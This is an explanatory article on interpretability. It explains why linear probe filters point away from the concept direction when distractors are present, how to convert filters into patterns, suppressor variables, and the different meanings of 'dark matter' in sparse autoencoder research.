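# Distractors and Dark Matter in Neural Network Activations

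## What are distractors and dark matter?

In neural network research, a distractor is a part of a network's internal activity that varies for reasons unrelated to the concept a researcher is looking for. Dark matter is the part of that activity that a learned dictionary of concepts fails to reproduce. Both terms come from interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work by examining their internals as well as their outputs. Interpretability researchers want to find the direction inside a network that represents a concept such as "this text is in French" or "this image contains a cat", and distractors and dark matter both make this harder. The same piece of activity can be either, both or neither, depending on the concept and the dictionary.

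### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each image or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). An activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In language models, this space often has thousands of dimensions.

Single entries tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual working assumption, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the "linear representation hypothesis", is that directions are the meaningful units. Each feature (a concept or property that the network represents) has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. If French has the direction a₁ and legal language the direction a₂, a French contract produces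 something like y₁a₁ + y₂a₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the strengths. The intuition goes back to earlier work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

Chris Olah later noted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition combines the claim that every feature is a single direction with the claim that features add and scale as vectors do. The second claim can be true without the first. For example, if a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week look more like a continuous shape than seven separate directions, but they can still add to other features as vectors. Olah thought the second claim mattered much more.

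A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and networks seem to need more features than that. The proposed solution, superposition, is to represent features as directions that overlap slightly. For example, a plane holds only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold five spaced 72 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel. The overlap causes interference. Projecting an activation onto one spoke also picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of whatever lies on the next spoke, so if both features have strength 1, the readout is about 1.31 instead of 1. In thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller.

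Interference between features does little harm when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the extreme case of two features stored in one dimension, where one pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. A decoder that keeps only positive values can recover the first feature, and one that keeps only negative values can recover the second, with an error that vanishes as the features appear together less often. Any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. How much of a representation a researcher can recover therefore depends on the tool as well as the network.

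The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weight vector, w, is the probe's filter. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two such vectors match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means, which is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relation. A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of activation entries. Researchers can use it to compute the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most.

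### Where the word "distractor" comes from

The term "distractor" comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a recording with two channels. Channel 1 contains the brain signal of interest, s, drowned out by a strong distractor, d, such as a heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. Channel 2 contains only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. The best linear classifier computes x₁ − x₂ = s, which gives the channels weights of 1 and −1. A neuroscientist who took large weights as a sign of where the brain signal occurs would wrongly conclude that channel 2 contains it. In the paper's example, a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could make the same mistake.

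In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to artificial networks (Sven Dähne co-wrote both papers). They examined methods that explain an image classifier's decision by projecting its output back onto the pixels. Before turning to deep networks, they tested these methods on a linear model with two inputs, which is the heartbeat example written with vectors. The signal lies along (1, 0), the distractor lies along (1, 1), and the optimal filter is (1, −1).

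In general form the model reads

x = a·y + d

where x is the activation and y is a number, the strength of the concept under study. The vector a is the concept direction: the direction in which activations move when y changes and all else stays fixed. The product a·y is the signal. The distractor d is everything in the activation that varies independently of y. A filter that reads the concept perfectly has to give w·a = 1 and w·d = 0, and since the second condition depends on the distractor, the filter will usually turn away from the concept direction. In the two-input example the cosine similarity between them is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

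In this model, d does not have to be noise in the everyday sense. Haufe and colleagues note in a footnote that the "signals of no interest" include the activity of every brain process not under study. Similarly, for a researcher looking for French in a network's activations, legal language, topic and tone are all distractors, however useful they are for predicting the next word.

Whether a component is a distractor depends on the data as well as the concept, because a distractor must vary independently of the concept. If most of the French texts in a dataset happen to be contracts, legal language covaries with French and is no longer a distractor. A model fitted to that dataset will include part of the legal-language component in the signal.

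Kindermans and colleagues reserve the word "distractor" for interference with structure and treat isotropic noise separately. Isotropic noise has equal variance in every direction and no correlations between entries. No filter can cancel it, because no second channel carries a copy to subtract; only averaging over several measurements helps. In the wider sense of the word, isotropic noise is also a distractor, since it varies independently of the concept, but it does not change the filter's direction.

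### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires somebody to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to find the features without naming them. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, and it has two halves:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, turns the activation x into a much longer list f. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds the activation as x̂ by adding up the columns of the matrix W_dec, each multiplied by its entry in f. Those columns are the dictionary: one learned direction per latent, a latent being one entry of the dictionary together with its activation strength. Training minimises

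‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes every active latent so that the SAE describes each activation with few of them. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. In the OpenAI study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, setting the rest to zero.

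*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token in each SAE. One latent responds to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, x − x̂, is called the residual.

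### Three uses of "dark matter"

Olah introduced the phrase in July 2024, in the same collection of notes, to describe features too rare to find. The argument starts from a dictionary of 13 million features. This is probably the largest of the three SAEs, which has roughly 12 million latents left after excluding the 65% or so that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and about which streets cross. Olah supposed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the network has at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. The same argument applies to people, since Claude had information about Olah but the dictionary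 was far from containing a "Chris Olah" feature. There might also be features that only store memorised passages, and these could be even more numerous and rarer still.

This led Olah to suggest that most features in a network may be extremely rare, and that features below some frequency may be impossible to resolve in practice. In this picture, SAEs are telescopes and features are stars. Early SAEs showed the brightest stars, better ones show fainter stars, and a large part of the sky may stay dark. Olah used "dark matter" in its original astronomical sense, for something nobody can observe directly but whose influence is visible, and hoped that researchers might study rare features indirectly in the same way. It was unclear whether anyone would invent a dictionary method that was orders of magnitude more efficient.

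The argument from frequency has some support, since Templeton and colleagues found that whether an SAE learns a feature for a given city, food or chemical element depends predictably on how often it occurs. The step from knowledge to features is weaker, because a network that can answer a question about a coffee shop need not have a direction reserved for that shop. It might combine features for coffee, the neighborhood and the words of the name. The ratio guessed for San Francisco also may not hold for the whole dictionary. Anthropic asked readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and it seems right to treat the estimate the same way.

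In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" for a measurable quantity, all the variance in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained. This definition makes no assumption about what the residual contains. The residual includes rare features the SAE missed, but also the SAE's errors about features it did find, which are not dark matter in Olah's sense.

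Most of a network's features could be dark even if most of the variance in its activations is explained. If a network had a billion features, each active on one token in a billion, they would outnumber Olah's 13 million about 77 to 1. Yet together they would add an average of only one active feature per token to the few hundred latents an SAE already uses. Any particular one of them would almost certainly be absent from the sample of about 247,000 activations that Engels and colleagues measured.

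The remaining use of "dark matter" refers to a suspected cause of reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that the error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow, and they suggested that activations might contain some "unstructured noise" that no dictionary of sparse features captures well. They did not call this noise dark matter, but later writers discuss it as such. If such noise exists, it would remain even with a dictionary large enough to find Olah's rare features.

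The phrase has since been used more broadly. Shi and colleagues list published "dark matter" figures that variously measure unexplained variance, the share of traced computational paths that run through reconstruction errors, and the proportion of prompts for which researchers judged their own explanation satisfying. They warn against comparing these figures because the denominators differ. Unexplained variance is the most useful default because two laboratories can apply its definition and get the same answer.

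### One component in several roles

A small example shows how the two terms cross. Take activations with two entries, give French the direction (1, 0) and legal language the direction (1, 1), and let the two vary independently. A text with French at strength 2 and legal language at strength 3 has the activation

2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3)

For a researcher studying French, the legal component (3, 3) is the distractor, and the filter (1, −1) removes it, leaving 5 − 3 = 2. If the researcher is studying legal language instead, (3, 3) is the signal and French is the distractor, so the filter (0, 1) gives the correct value, 3.

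A dictionary whose only entry is the French direction can get no closer to (5, 3) than (5, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 3). The dictionary has no entry for legal language, and the residual is dark matter in Engels and colleagues' sense. The residual contains only part of the missing legal component, (3, 3). The rest, (3, 0), is in the reconstruction, where the French latent is 5 although French has strength 2. A missing feature can therefore distort the latents a dictionary does have, and the residual alone understates what is missing.

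Adding a second dictionary entry along (1, 1) lets the dictionary rebuild the activation exactly, which eliminates the dark matter. A probe for French still needs the filter (1, −1) to cancel the distractor, because improving the dictionary doesn't change how the network's activations vary.

### What "unstructured" can mean

Gao and colleagues' phrase "unstructured noise" is ambiguous, and much of the argument about dark matter depends on its meaning. A component might be unstructured because it has no correlations. The pure case is isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, so no direction stands out for either a probe or a dictionary.

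It might instead lack sparse structure, which is a different property. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study models in which a few activation entries become far larger than all the others. Up to 99.9% of the variance in these models lies along the first principal component, so the covariance is highly structured. But there is no unique way to write this component as a sum of a few dictionary entries, and each SAE they trained reconstructed it from a different set of latents.

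"Unstructured" may also mean only that nobody has worked out what the component does. SAEs regularly contain dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens and which researchers had found hard to interpret. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that a new SAE learns virtually no dense latents if it is trained on activations from which the subspace spanned by the original ones has been removed. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the network and are not just by-products of SAE training. Several have identifiable functions, such as encoding a token's position in the text, tracking parts of speech, or helping to regulate entropy, which is how spread out the model's next-token prediction is. Further study can reveal the meaning of a component that seemed unstructured, unless it is isotropic noise, which has no sparse description to find.

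The readings have different consequences for probes and SAEs. Correlations change the direction of a probe's filter, while a lack of sparse structure prevents a sparse dictionary from working well. If the noise suspected by Gao and colleagues is isotropic, it limits SAEs but leaves the direction of a probe's filter largely unchanged. If it is Gaussian but strongly correlated, it is a distractor for every concept that varies independently of it, and a sparse dictionary will also represent it poorly.

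## Why does an accurate linear classifier point away from the concept it detects?

A filter has to respond to the concept and ignore everything else. Haufe and colleagues point out that the concept direction would be the best filter if only the response to the concept mattered. But ignoring the distractor usually requires a different direction, as close as possible to perpendicular to the strongest interference. Training selects the weights that best predict the label, so the filter is a compromise between the two requirements.

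### Turning the distractor turns the filter

In the two-channel recording (x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d), suppose the brain signal s is −1 or 1, equally often, and the heartbeat d has a standard deviation of 3. The readout along the concept direction is channel 1, which has a correlation of only 0.32 with the signal. Channel 2 is uncorrelated with the signal, but the filter (1, −1) subtracts it from channel 1 and recovers the signal perfectly.

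The weights change if the heartbeat reaches the channels with different strengths. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), gives the general form. If x₁ = a₁s + d₁ρ and x₂ = d₂ρ, where ρ is the distractor's strength, the perfect filter is

w = (1/a₁, −d₁/(a₁d₂))

The ratio of the second weight to the first is −d₁/d₂, which depends only on the distractor. If a₁ = 1 and channel 2 picks up a tenth as much heartbeat as channel 1, the filter is (1, −10), because it has to scale up the weak copy before subtracting it. This filter makes no errors but lies 84 degrees from the concept direction.

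Kindermans and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. In their two-input model, the filter must stay perpendicular to the distractor, so the two turn together. When the distractor is 45 degrees from the concept direction, the filter is 45 degrees from it on the other side. If the distractor moves to 10 degrees from the concept direction, the filter moves to 80. The filter aligns with the concept direction only when the distractor is perpendicular to that direction.

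Turning the concept direction while the distractor stays fixed has much less effect on the filter, which may change length or flip sign but stays on the same line. With the distractor along (1, 1), the filter (1, −1) recovers the concept perfectly whether the concept direction is (1, 0), (0, −1) or (3, 2). Researchers therefore can't work out the concept direction from the filter alone, and Kindermans and colleagues conclude that it has to be learned from data.

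### The general formula

Real activations have many entries and many distractors, and usually no filter cancels all of them. The best filter is then the one that leaves the least interference. Take the model x = a·y + d again, and assume that d averages zero, since a classifier's threshold can absorb any constant. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of d. For any filter scaled so that w·a = 1, the readout is

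w·x = y + w·d

The error is w·d, and its variance is wᵀΣw (the matrix multiplied by w from both sides). The filter that minimises this variance is

w* = Σ⁻¹a / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ and the denominator is a number that only sets the length. To see why, write any competing filter as w* + u. It also has to satisfy w·a = 1, so u·a = 0. Its error variance is

w*ᵀΣw* + 2uᵀΣw* + uᵀΣu

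Since Σw* is a multiple of a, the middle term is a multiple of u·a, which is zero. The last term is a variance, so it can't be negative. Therefore no competitor does better than w*, and the optimal filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹a.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ divides the concept direction by the distractor's variance along each of the distractor's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its variation is uncorrelated. If the concept direction has equal parts along one axis with variance 10 and another with variance 1, the filter has ten times as much weight along the second. A small part of the concept direction can therefore dominate the filter if the distractor hardly varies along that axis.

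Standard classifiers follow this formula. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the difference in means between two classes by the inverse of their shared covariance matrix. Haufe and colleagues note that this is the best possible rule when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. In the model above, the distractor has the same average in both classes, so the difference in means lies along a and LDA's filter lies along Σ⁻¹a. Least-squares regression uses the covariance of the whole activation, including the signal. The signal adds variance only along a, which changes the filter's length but not its direction.

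### A worked example

Haufe and colleagues work through a case in which the filter gives more weight to the channel without any signal. Two classes of brain recordings have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1 differs between them. Both classes have the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

with the rows separated by a semicolon. Its inverse is [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] divided by 0.063. Multiplying this by the concept direction (1, 0) gives (0.15, 0.30)/0.063, which is proportional to (1, 2). The filter gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 and lies 63 degrees from the concept direction.

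Pointing away from the concept makes the classifier more accurate. In the paper's simulated data, channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and channel 2 alone has one of 0.04, which is chance variation around zero. The output of the filter (1, 2) has a correlation of 0.92. Compared with channel 1 alone, the filter keeps the distance between the class means at 3 but reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. For Gaussian classes of equal size, this lowers the error rate from about 7% to about 1%.

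Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a formula that explains the factor of 2. If only channel 1 contains the concept, the noise in the channels has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and c is the correlation between the two noises, then

w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

The right-hand side, without its minus sign, is the slope of the line that best predicts channel 1's noise from channel 2. In the example the slope is −0.30/0.15 = −2, so when channel 2 reads 1, the predicted noise in channel 1 is −2. The filter subtracts this prediction from channel 1, giving x₁ + 2x₂. If the noises are uncorrelated, channel 2 doesn't help predict channel 1's noise, so its weight is zero.

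Haufe and colleagues chose the covariance matrix to produce this filter, so the example shows that such a filter can occur, but not how often.

### How far can the filter turn?

The limit depends on how uneven the distractor is. Let κ be the condition number of Σ, the distractor's largest variance in any direction divided by its smallest. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about matrices, implies that

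cosine between w* and a ≥ 2√κ/(1 + κ)

The proof is short. Write B for Σ⁻¹ and let m and M be its smallest and largest eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its axes. Every eigenvalue b lies between m and M, so (M − b)(b − m) is never negative. Applying this to the vector a gives

(M + m)·aᵀBa ≥ ‖Ba‖² + mM‖a‖²

The right-hand side is at least 2√(mM)·‖a‖·‖Ba‖, because x² + y² ≥ 2xy for any real numbers x and y. Dividing both sides by (M + m)·‖a‖·‖Ba‖ turns the left side into the cosine of the angle between a and Ba and the right side into the bound, since κ = M/m.

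*Trajectory-Wise Certification for Vector-Field Mirror Descent with Deterministic Finite Differences* (2026) uses the same bound in optimization to limit the angle between the direction of steepest descent and the straight line to the minimum. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix doesn't turn at all, and operator theory describes the worst case with a "first antieigenvalue". *Computation of antieigenvalues of bounded linear operators via centre of mass* (2010) describes this as the cosine of the largest angle through which an operator can turn any vector.

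In Haufe's example, the distractor's variance is 1.113 along its loudest axis and 0.057 along its quietest, so κ is about 19.7. For this κ, the cosine between the filter and the concept direction can't fall below 0.43. The actual cosine is 0.45, so the filter turns almost as far as it can. The loudest axis lies 17 degrees from the concept direction, and the filter would turn furthest at 13 degrees. If the loudest axis lay exactly along the concept direction, the filter wouldn't turn at all. The distractor would still interfere heavily with detection, but no other direction would contain a copy of it for the filter to subtract.

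The bound loosens quickly as κ grows. The filter can turn by up to 55 degrees when κ = 10, 79 degrees when κ = 100 and 89 degrees when κ = 10,000. In Delisle and Tan's language models, one direction holds up to 99.9% of the variance. At that extreme, κ is at least 999 and the bound exceeds 86 degrees. The actual angle depends on where the concept direction lies relative to the distractor's axes.

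The optimal filter always stays within 90 degrees of the concept direction, because the cosine is positive for every κ, but its individual weights can be zero or have the opposite sign to the concept's effect. Suppose the concept raises channel 1 by 1 and channel 2 by 0.5, and both channels have noise of variance 1. If the noise is uncorrelated, the filter is proportional to (1, 0.5), which matches the concept direction. With a noise correlation of 0.5, it is proportional to (1, 0), so channel 2 gets no weight even though it contains the concept. With a correlation of 0.9, it is proportional to (0.55, −0.40), so the weight on channel 2 is negative even though the concept raises that channel. Haufe and colleagues warn about both kinds of error, and about large weights on channels that contain no signal.

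### Noise that does not turn the filter

The formula also explains why isotropic noise doesn't change the filter's direction. Its covariance matrix is σ²I, where σ² is its variance and I is the identity matrix, so Σ⁻¹a = a/σ². The error variance is σ²‖w‖², which depends only on the filter's length, so the best filter is the shortest one with w·a = 1. As Kindermans and colleagues observe, that filter lies along a. Turning it away from a would reduce its response to the concept without cancelling any noise. In a regression, isotropic noise shrinks the weights but doesn't change their direction.

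More generally, the filter stays on the concept direction a whenever a is an eigenvector of Σ. A readout along any direction perpendicular to a contains none of the concept, so it measures only the distractor. If that readout is correlated with the noise along a, subtracting some of it cancels part of the noise and improves the classifier, so the filter turns away from a. When a is an eigenvector of Σ, no perpendicular readout is correlated with the noise along a, so turning the filter would not improve the classifier.

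Noise doesn't have to be isotropic to meet this condition, and noise that is independent across the activation's entries can still fail it. For example, if the concept direction is (1, 1) and the entries have independent noise with variances of 1 and 4, the filter is proportional to (4, 1), which is 31 degrees from the concept direction. The first entry gets more weight because it is less noisy. The distortion is milder than in the heartbeat example because, with independent noise, each entry's weight is its component of the concept direction divided by its noise variance, so an entry without the concept gets a weight of zero.

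A linear classifier gives weight to an entry that contains no signal only when noise is correlated across entries. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give an example with two voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a brain scanner measures. Only one voxel contains a signal. A map of the classifier's weights correctly identifies that voxel if the noise in the two is independent, but if they share noise, the uninformative voxel gets a negative weight.

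Real activations probably contain both distractors and isotropic noise, and the isotropic noise pulls the filter back toward the concept direction. In Kindermans and colleagues' toy model, if the distractor's strength has a variance of 1, adding isotropic noise with a variance of 0.1 moves the filter from 45 degrees away from the concept direction to 42 degrees. Noise with a variance of 1 moves it to 27 degrees, and noise with a variance of 9 moves it to 6 degrees. The optimal filter relies less on channel 2 as that channel's own noise grows, because subtracting the channel then removes less interference.

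### Suppressor variables

Statisticians knew about this effect long before brain imaging. A suppressor variable improves a prediction although it has no relation to the outcome by itself, and *Scrutinizing XAI* traces the idea to a 1941 work by Horst and colleagues. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. Whether a reading is unusual then depends on the patient's age, so a model that predicts the disease gives age a substantial weight, even though age alone would not help to predict the disease.

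Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, show how this looks in an ordinary regression. The first predictor has a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, the second has a correlation of zero, and the predictors have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. In a regression on both, the first has a weight of 0.69 and the second has a weight of −0.41. Adding the second predictor raises the explained variance from 19% to 30%. If the second predictor's correlation with the outcome is 0.10 instead of zero, its weight is still negative, at −0.26.

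Nickerson and Brown also say that suppression is less common than redundancy, in which each correlated predictor keeps its sign but gets a smaller weight than it would have alone. For example, two predictors with correlations of 0.44 and 0.33 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other get weights of 0.38 and 0.10. This claim is about regressions in general and doesn't settle how common suppression is in neural networks.

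A variable that carries no information about the label on its own can still help predict it. In the heartbeat example, with a signal of −1 or 1, we can't infer anything about the signal from a reading of 4 in channel 2 alone. But if channel 1 reads 5, a reading of 4 in channel 2 means that the signal is 1, and a reading of 6 means that it is −1. In causal terms, channel 1 is a collider, a variable with two independent causes, and knowing its value makes the causes informative about each other. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and this "collider bias" as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

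The distractor is the heartbeat, a component of the recording, while the suppressor is channel 2, a measured variable that helps to remove it. Usage varies, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) applies "suppressor" to the heartbeat itself. The distinction matters in a neural network, where a concept may be spread over so many entries that none is free of it. Suppression is still possible there, because every direction perpendicular to the concept direction gives a readout without the concept, and any of these readouts can serve as the suppressor.

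Wilming and colleagues also distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the label and another feature and so create a spurious association between the two. Their example is a watermark on images. A classifier that relies on the watermark may fail on new images without it.

Relying on a suppressor is risky because the filter works only while the noise correlations stay the same. Suppose the covariance in Haufe's Gaussian example changed from −0.30 to 0.30 after training. The filter (1, 2) would then add the noises instead of cancelling them, and its correlation with the label would fall from 0.92 to about 0.67. Channel 1 alone would still have a correlation of 0.83.

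### Do large misleading weights occur in practice?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that Haufe's examples are special cases in which the signal is weak compared with the noise. They tested this with electrocorticography, which records from electrodes implanted inside the skull. For noise, they used five minutes of real recordings from 38 usable channels in an epilepsy patient resting with closed eyes. They split the recording into trials, randomly assigned these to two imaginary conditions, A and B, and added an artificial signal to some channels in the A trials. They ended up with 60 A trials and 56 B trials, and knew exactly which channels contained the signal.

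They varied the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times the noise level and the number of channels with a signal from 2 to 38. For each combination, they trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM), which maximizes the gap between the classes, and sparse multiple kernel learning (MKL), which groups the features by channel and is designed to use few channels. They then compared the classifiers' weights with the added signal.

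Signal-free channels got high weights when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. In most cases, they were unlikely to be among the ten channels with the highest weights. Tests that examined each channel separately also produced some false positives, so they aren't a perfect standard of comparison. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted to show where the signal is, though they admit it's hard to know whether this holds for a given problem.

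This is a fair answer to the claim that classifier weights are always useless, but a weaker one to Haufe's argument, which depends on correlations in the noise. The study didn't vary those correlations, as its authors acknowledge, and it placed the signals without regard to them. In Haufe and colleagues' 64-channel simulation, the data were 10% signal, 60% structured distractor and 30% other noise. Every filter had large weights in a corner of the sensor grid that contained no signal, and these weights were highly stable across repetitions.

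The top-ten measure also depends on how many channels have a signal. If 36 of the 38 channels have one, at most two of the top ten can be wrong, but if only two channels do, at least eight must be wrong. Low error rates for widely distributed signals are therefore partly a result of how the measure works.

Signal strength affects the SVM's direction, probably because an SVM doesn't compute the optimal filter Σ⁻¹a, whose direction is the same however strong the signal is. Each trial had about 38,000 features (38 channels at 1,001 time points), far too many to estimate their covariance from 116 trials. SVM training also penalizes large weights. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, small weights along the concept direction already separate the classes, so canceling the noise would bring little further benefit. If this is right, a classifier trained on a strong signal can point close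 to the concept direction even though the optimal filter doesn't.

The weights in the study matched the added signal less closely in direction than at the level of whole channels. Averaged over all the combinations, the cosine similarity between the weights and the signal was 0.66 for the SVM, an angle of about 49 degrees, and 0.58 for MKL. Agreement at the channel level was 0.84 and 0.72, but the SVM's channel scores average the absolute values of the weights, which hides any errors of sign. Channel-level agreement might be enough for a surgeon choosing between electrodes, but a researcher who wants the direction of a concept in a network's activations needs the finer comparison. By that measure, the average SVM was slightly further off than the filter in Kindermans and colleagues' toy model.

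## How can the concept's own direction be estimated?

A filter predicts the concept from the activation. To recover the concept's direction, researchers do the reverse and predict each entry of the activation from the concept. The resulting direction, called a pattern, has a value near zero at any entry that the filter uses only to cancel noise. They can compute a pattern from an existing filter or directly from labelled examples.

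### Converting a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear filter has exactly one matching pattern. Take a filter w and write ŝ = w·x for its readout, with the mean subtracted from both x and ŝ. We want a vector p such that

x = p·ŝ + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over the data removes the remainder, which leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = p·Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is itself w·x, the left side equals Σ_x·w, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the whole activation. Therefore

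p = Σ_x·w / Var(ŝ)

With several filters, the same steps give the theorem in its general form:

A = Σ_x·W·Σ_ŝ⁻¹

The columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are their patterns, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the readouts.

The formula repairs the filter (1, 2) from the Gaussian example, in which only channel 1 contains the signal. The noise covariance was [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15], and the class means of ±1.5 add 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, so

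Σ_x = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

Multiplying this covariance matrix by (1, 2) gives 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67 for channel 1 and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for channel 2. Dividing by the readout's variance, which is also 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0), which is the concept direction. This works because the optimal filter is the concept direction multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix, and multiplying by the covariance undoes that.

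The general form matters when concepts are correlated. Suppose French lies along (1, 0) and legal language along (1, 1). The perfect filters are then (1, −1) and (0, 1). When there are as many filters as dimensions, A is the inverse of Wᵀ, and in this example its columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both directions are correct even if most of the French texts are contracts.

The theorem gives the pattern of the readout, and a poor readout contains more than the concept. If w·a = 1, the readout is y + w·d, and the pattern is

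p = (Var(y)·a + Σ·w) / Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the distractor's covariance matrix, as before. The unwanted term Σ·w vanishes if the filter cancels the distractor completely and lies along a if the filter is optimal. Otherwise it pulls the pattern away. In the heartbeat recording, suppose someone reads the signal from channel 1 alone, with the filter (1, 0). The readout is mostly heartbeat, and its pattern is (1, 0.9), 42 degrees from the concept direction. Here the filter was already right and the conversion spoiled it. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately a readout predicts the label before interpreting its pattern.

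### The difference in means

Labelled data removes the need for a filter. Replacing the readout with the label gives Cov(x, y)/Var(y). In the model x = a·y + d, the distractor d is uncorrelated with y, so Cov(x, y) = a·Var(y) and the ratio equals a.

If the label is 1 or 0, this estimate is the difference in means, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space*. Let q be the share of examples with the concept, m₁ their mean activation and m₀ the mean of the others. The overall mean is q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀, so

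Cov(x, y) = q·m₁ − q·[q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀] = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)

The label's variance is also q(1 − q), so dividing by it leaves m₁ − m₀. Since q cancels, class imbalance doesn't bias the direction.

For least-squares regression and LDA, converting the filter gives a vector proportional to the difference in means. Training the classifier improves detection but not the estimate of the direction. The conversion is still useful when there are no labels, for example when an unsupervised method has found the filter.

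The pattern and the difference in means need not match exactly for logistic regression, a classifier that estimates probabilities, or for filters trained with a penalty on their weights. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 penalized logistic probes on two language models, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each. Each probe predicted whether copying an activation from the model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. The two vectors were very close, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99.

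Patterns also scale correctly when units change. Multiplying one activation entry by 1,000 makes it change 1,000 times as much when the concept changes, and the pattern's value for that entry grows by the same factor. Pahde and colleagues prove that the corresponding weight in an unpenalized logistic regression instead shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

### How much better patterns do

Haufe and colleagues compared filters and patterns in a 64-channel simulation in which only 10% of the data was signal. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 measurements and its own random noise covariance. The signal appeared in two corners of the 8 × 8 sensor grid, and the distractor overlapped with it in one of those corners. They computed the filters with three versions of logistic regression. One had no penalty, one had an L1 penalty on the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and one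 had an L2 penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks them all. They chose the strength of both penalties by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held out from training.

| Estimate | Correlation with the true signal pattern |
|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Filter, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Filter, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
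| Patterns from all three filters | 0.96–0.99 |

The three filters looked very different, but their patterns were almost the same. The filters also varied much more between datasets than the patterns did, because filters depend on the noise covariance. Correlation did worse than covariance because it divides by each channel's standard deviation. In the corner where the distractor overlapped the signal, the standard deviation was large, so the correlation was small even though the signal was as strong there as in the other corner.

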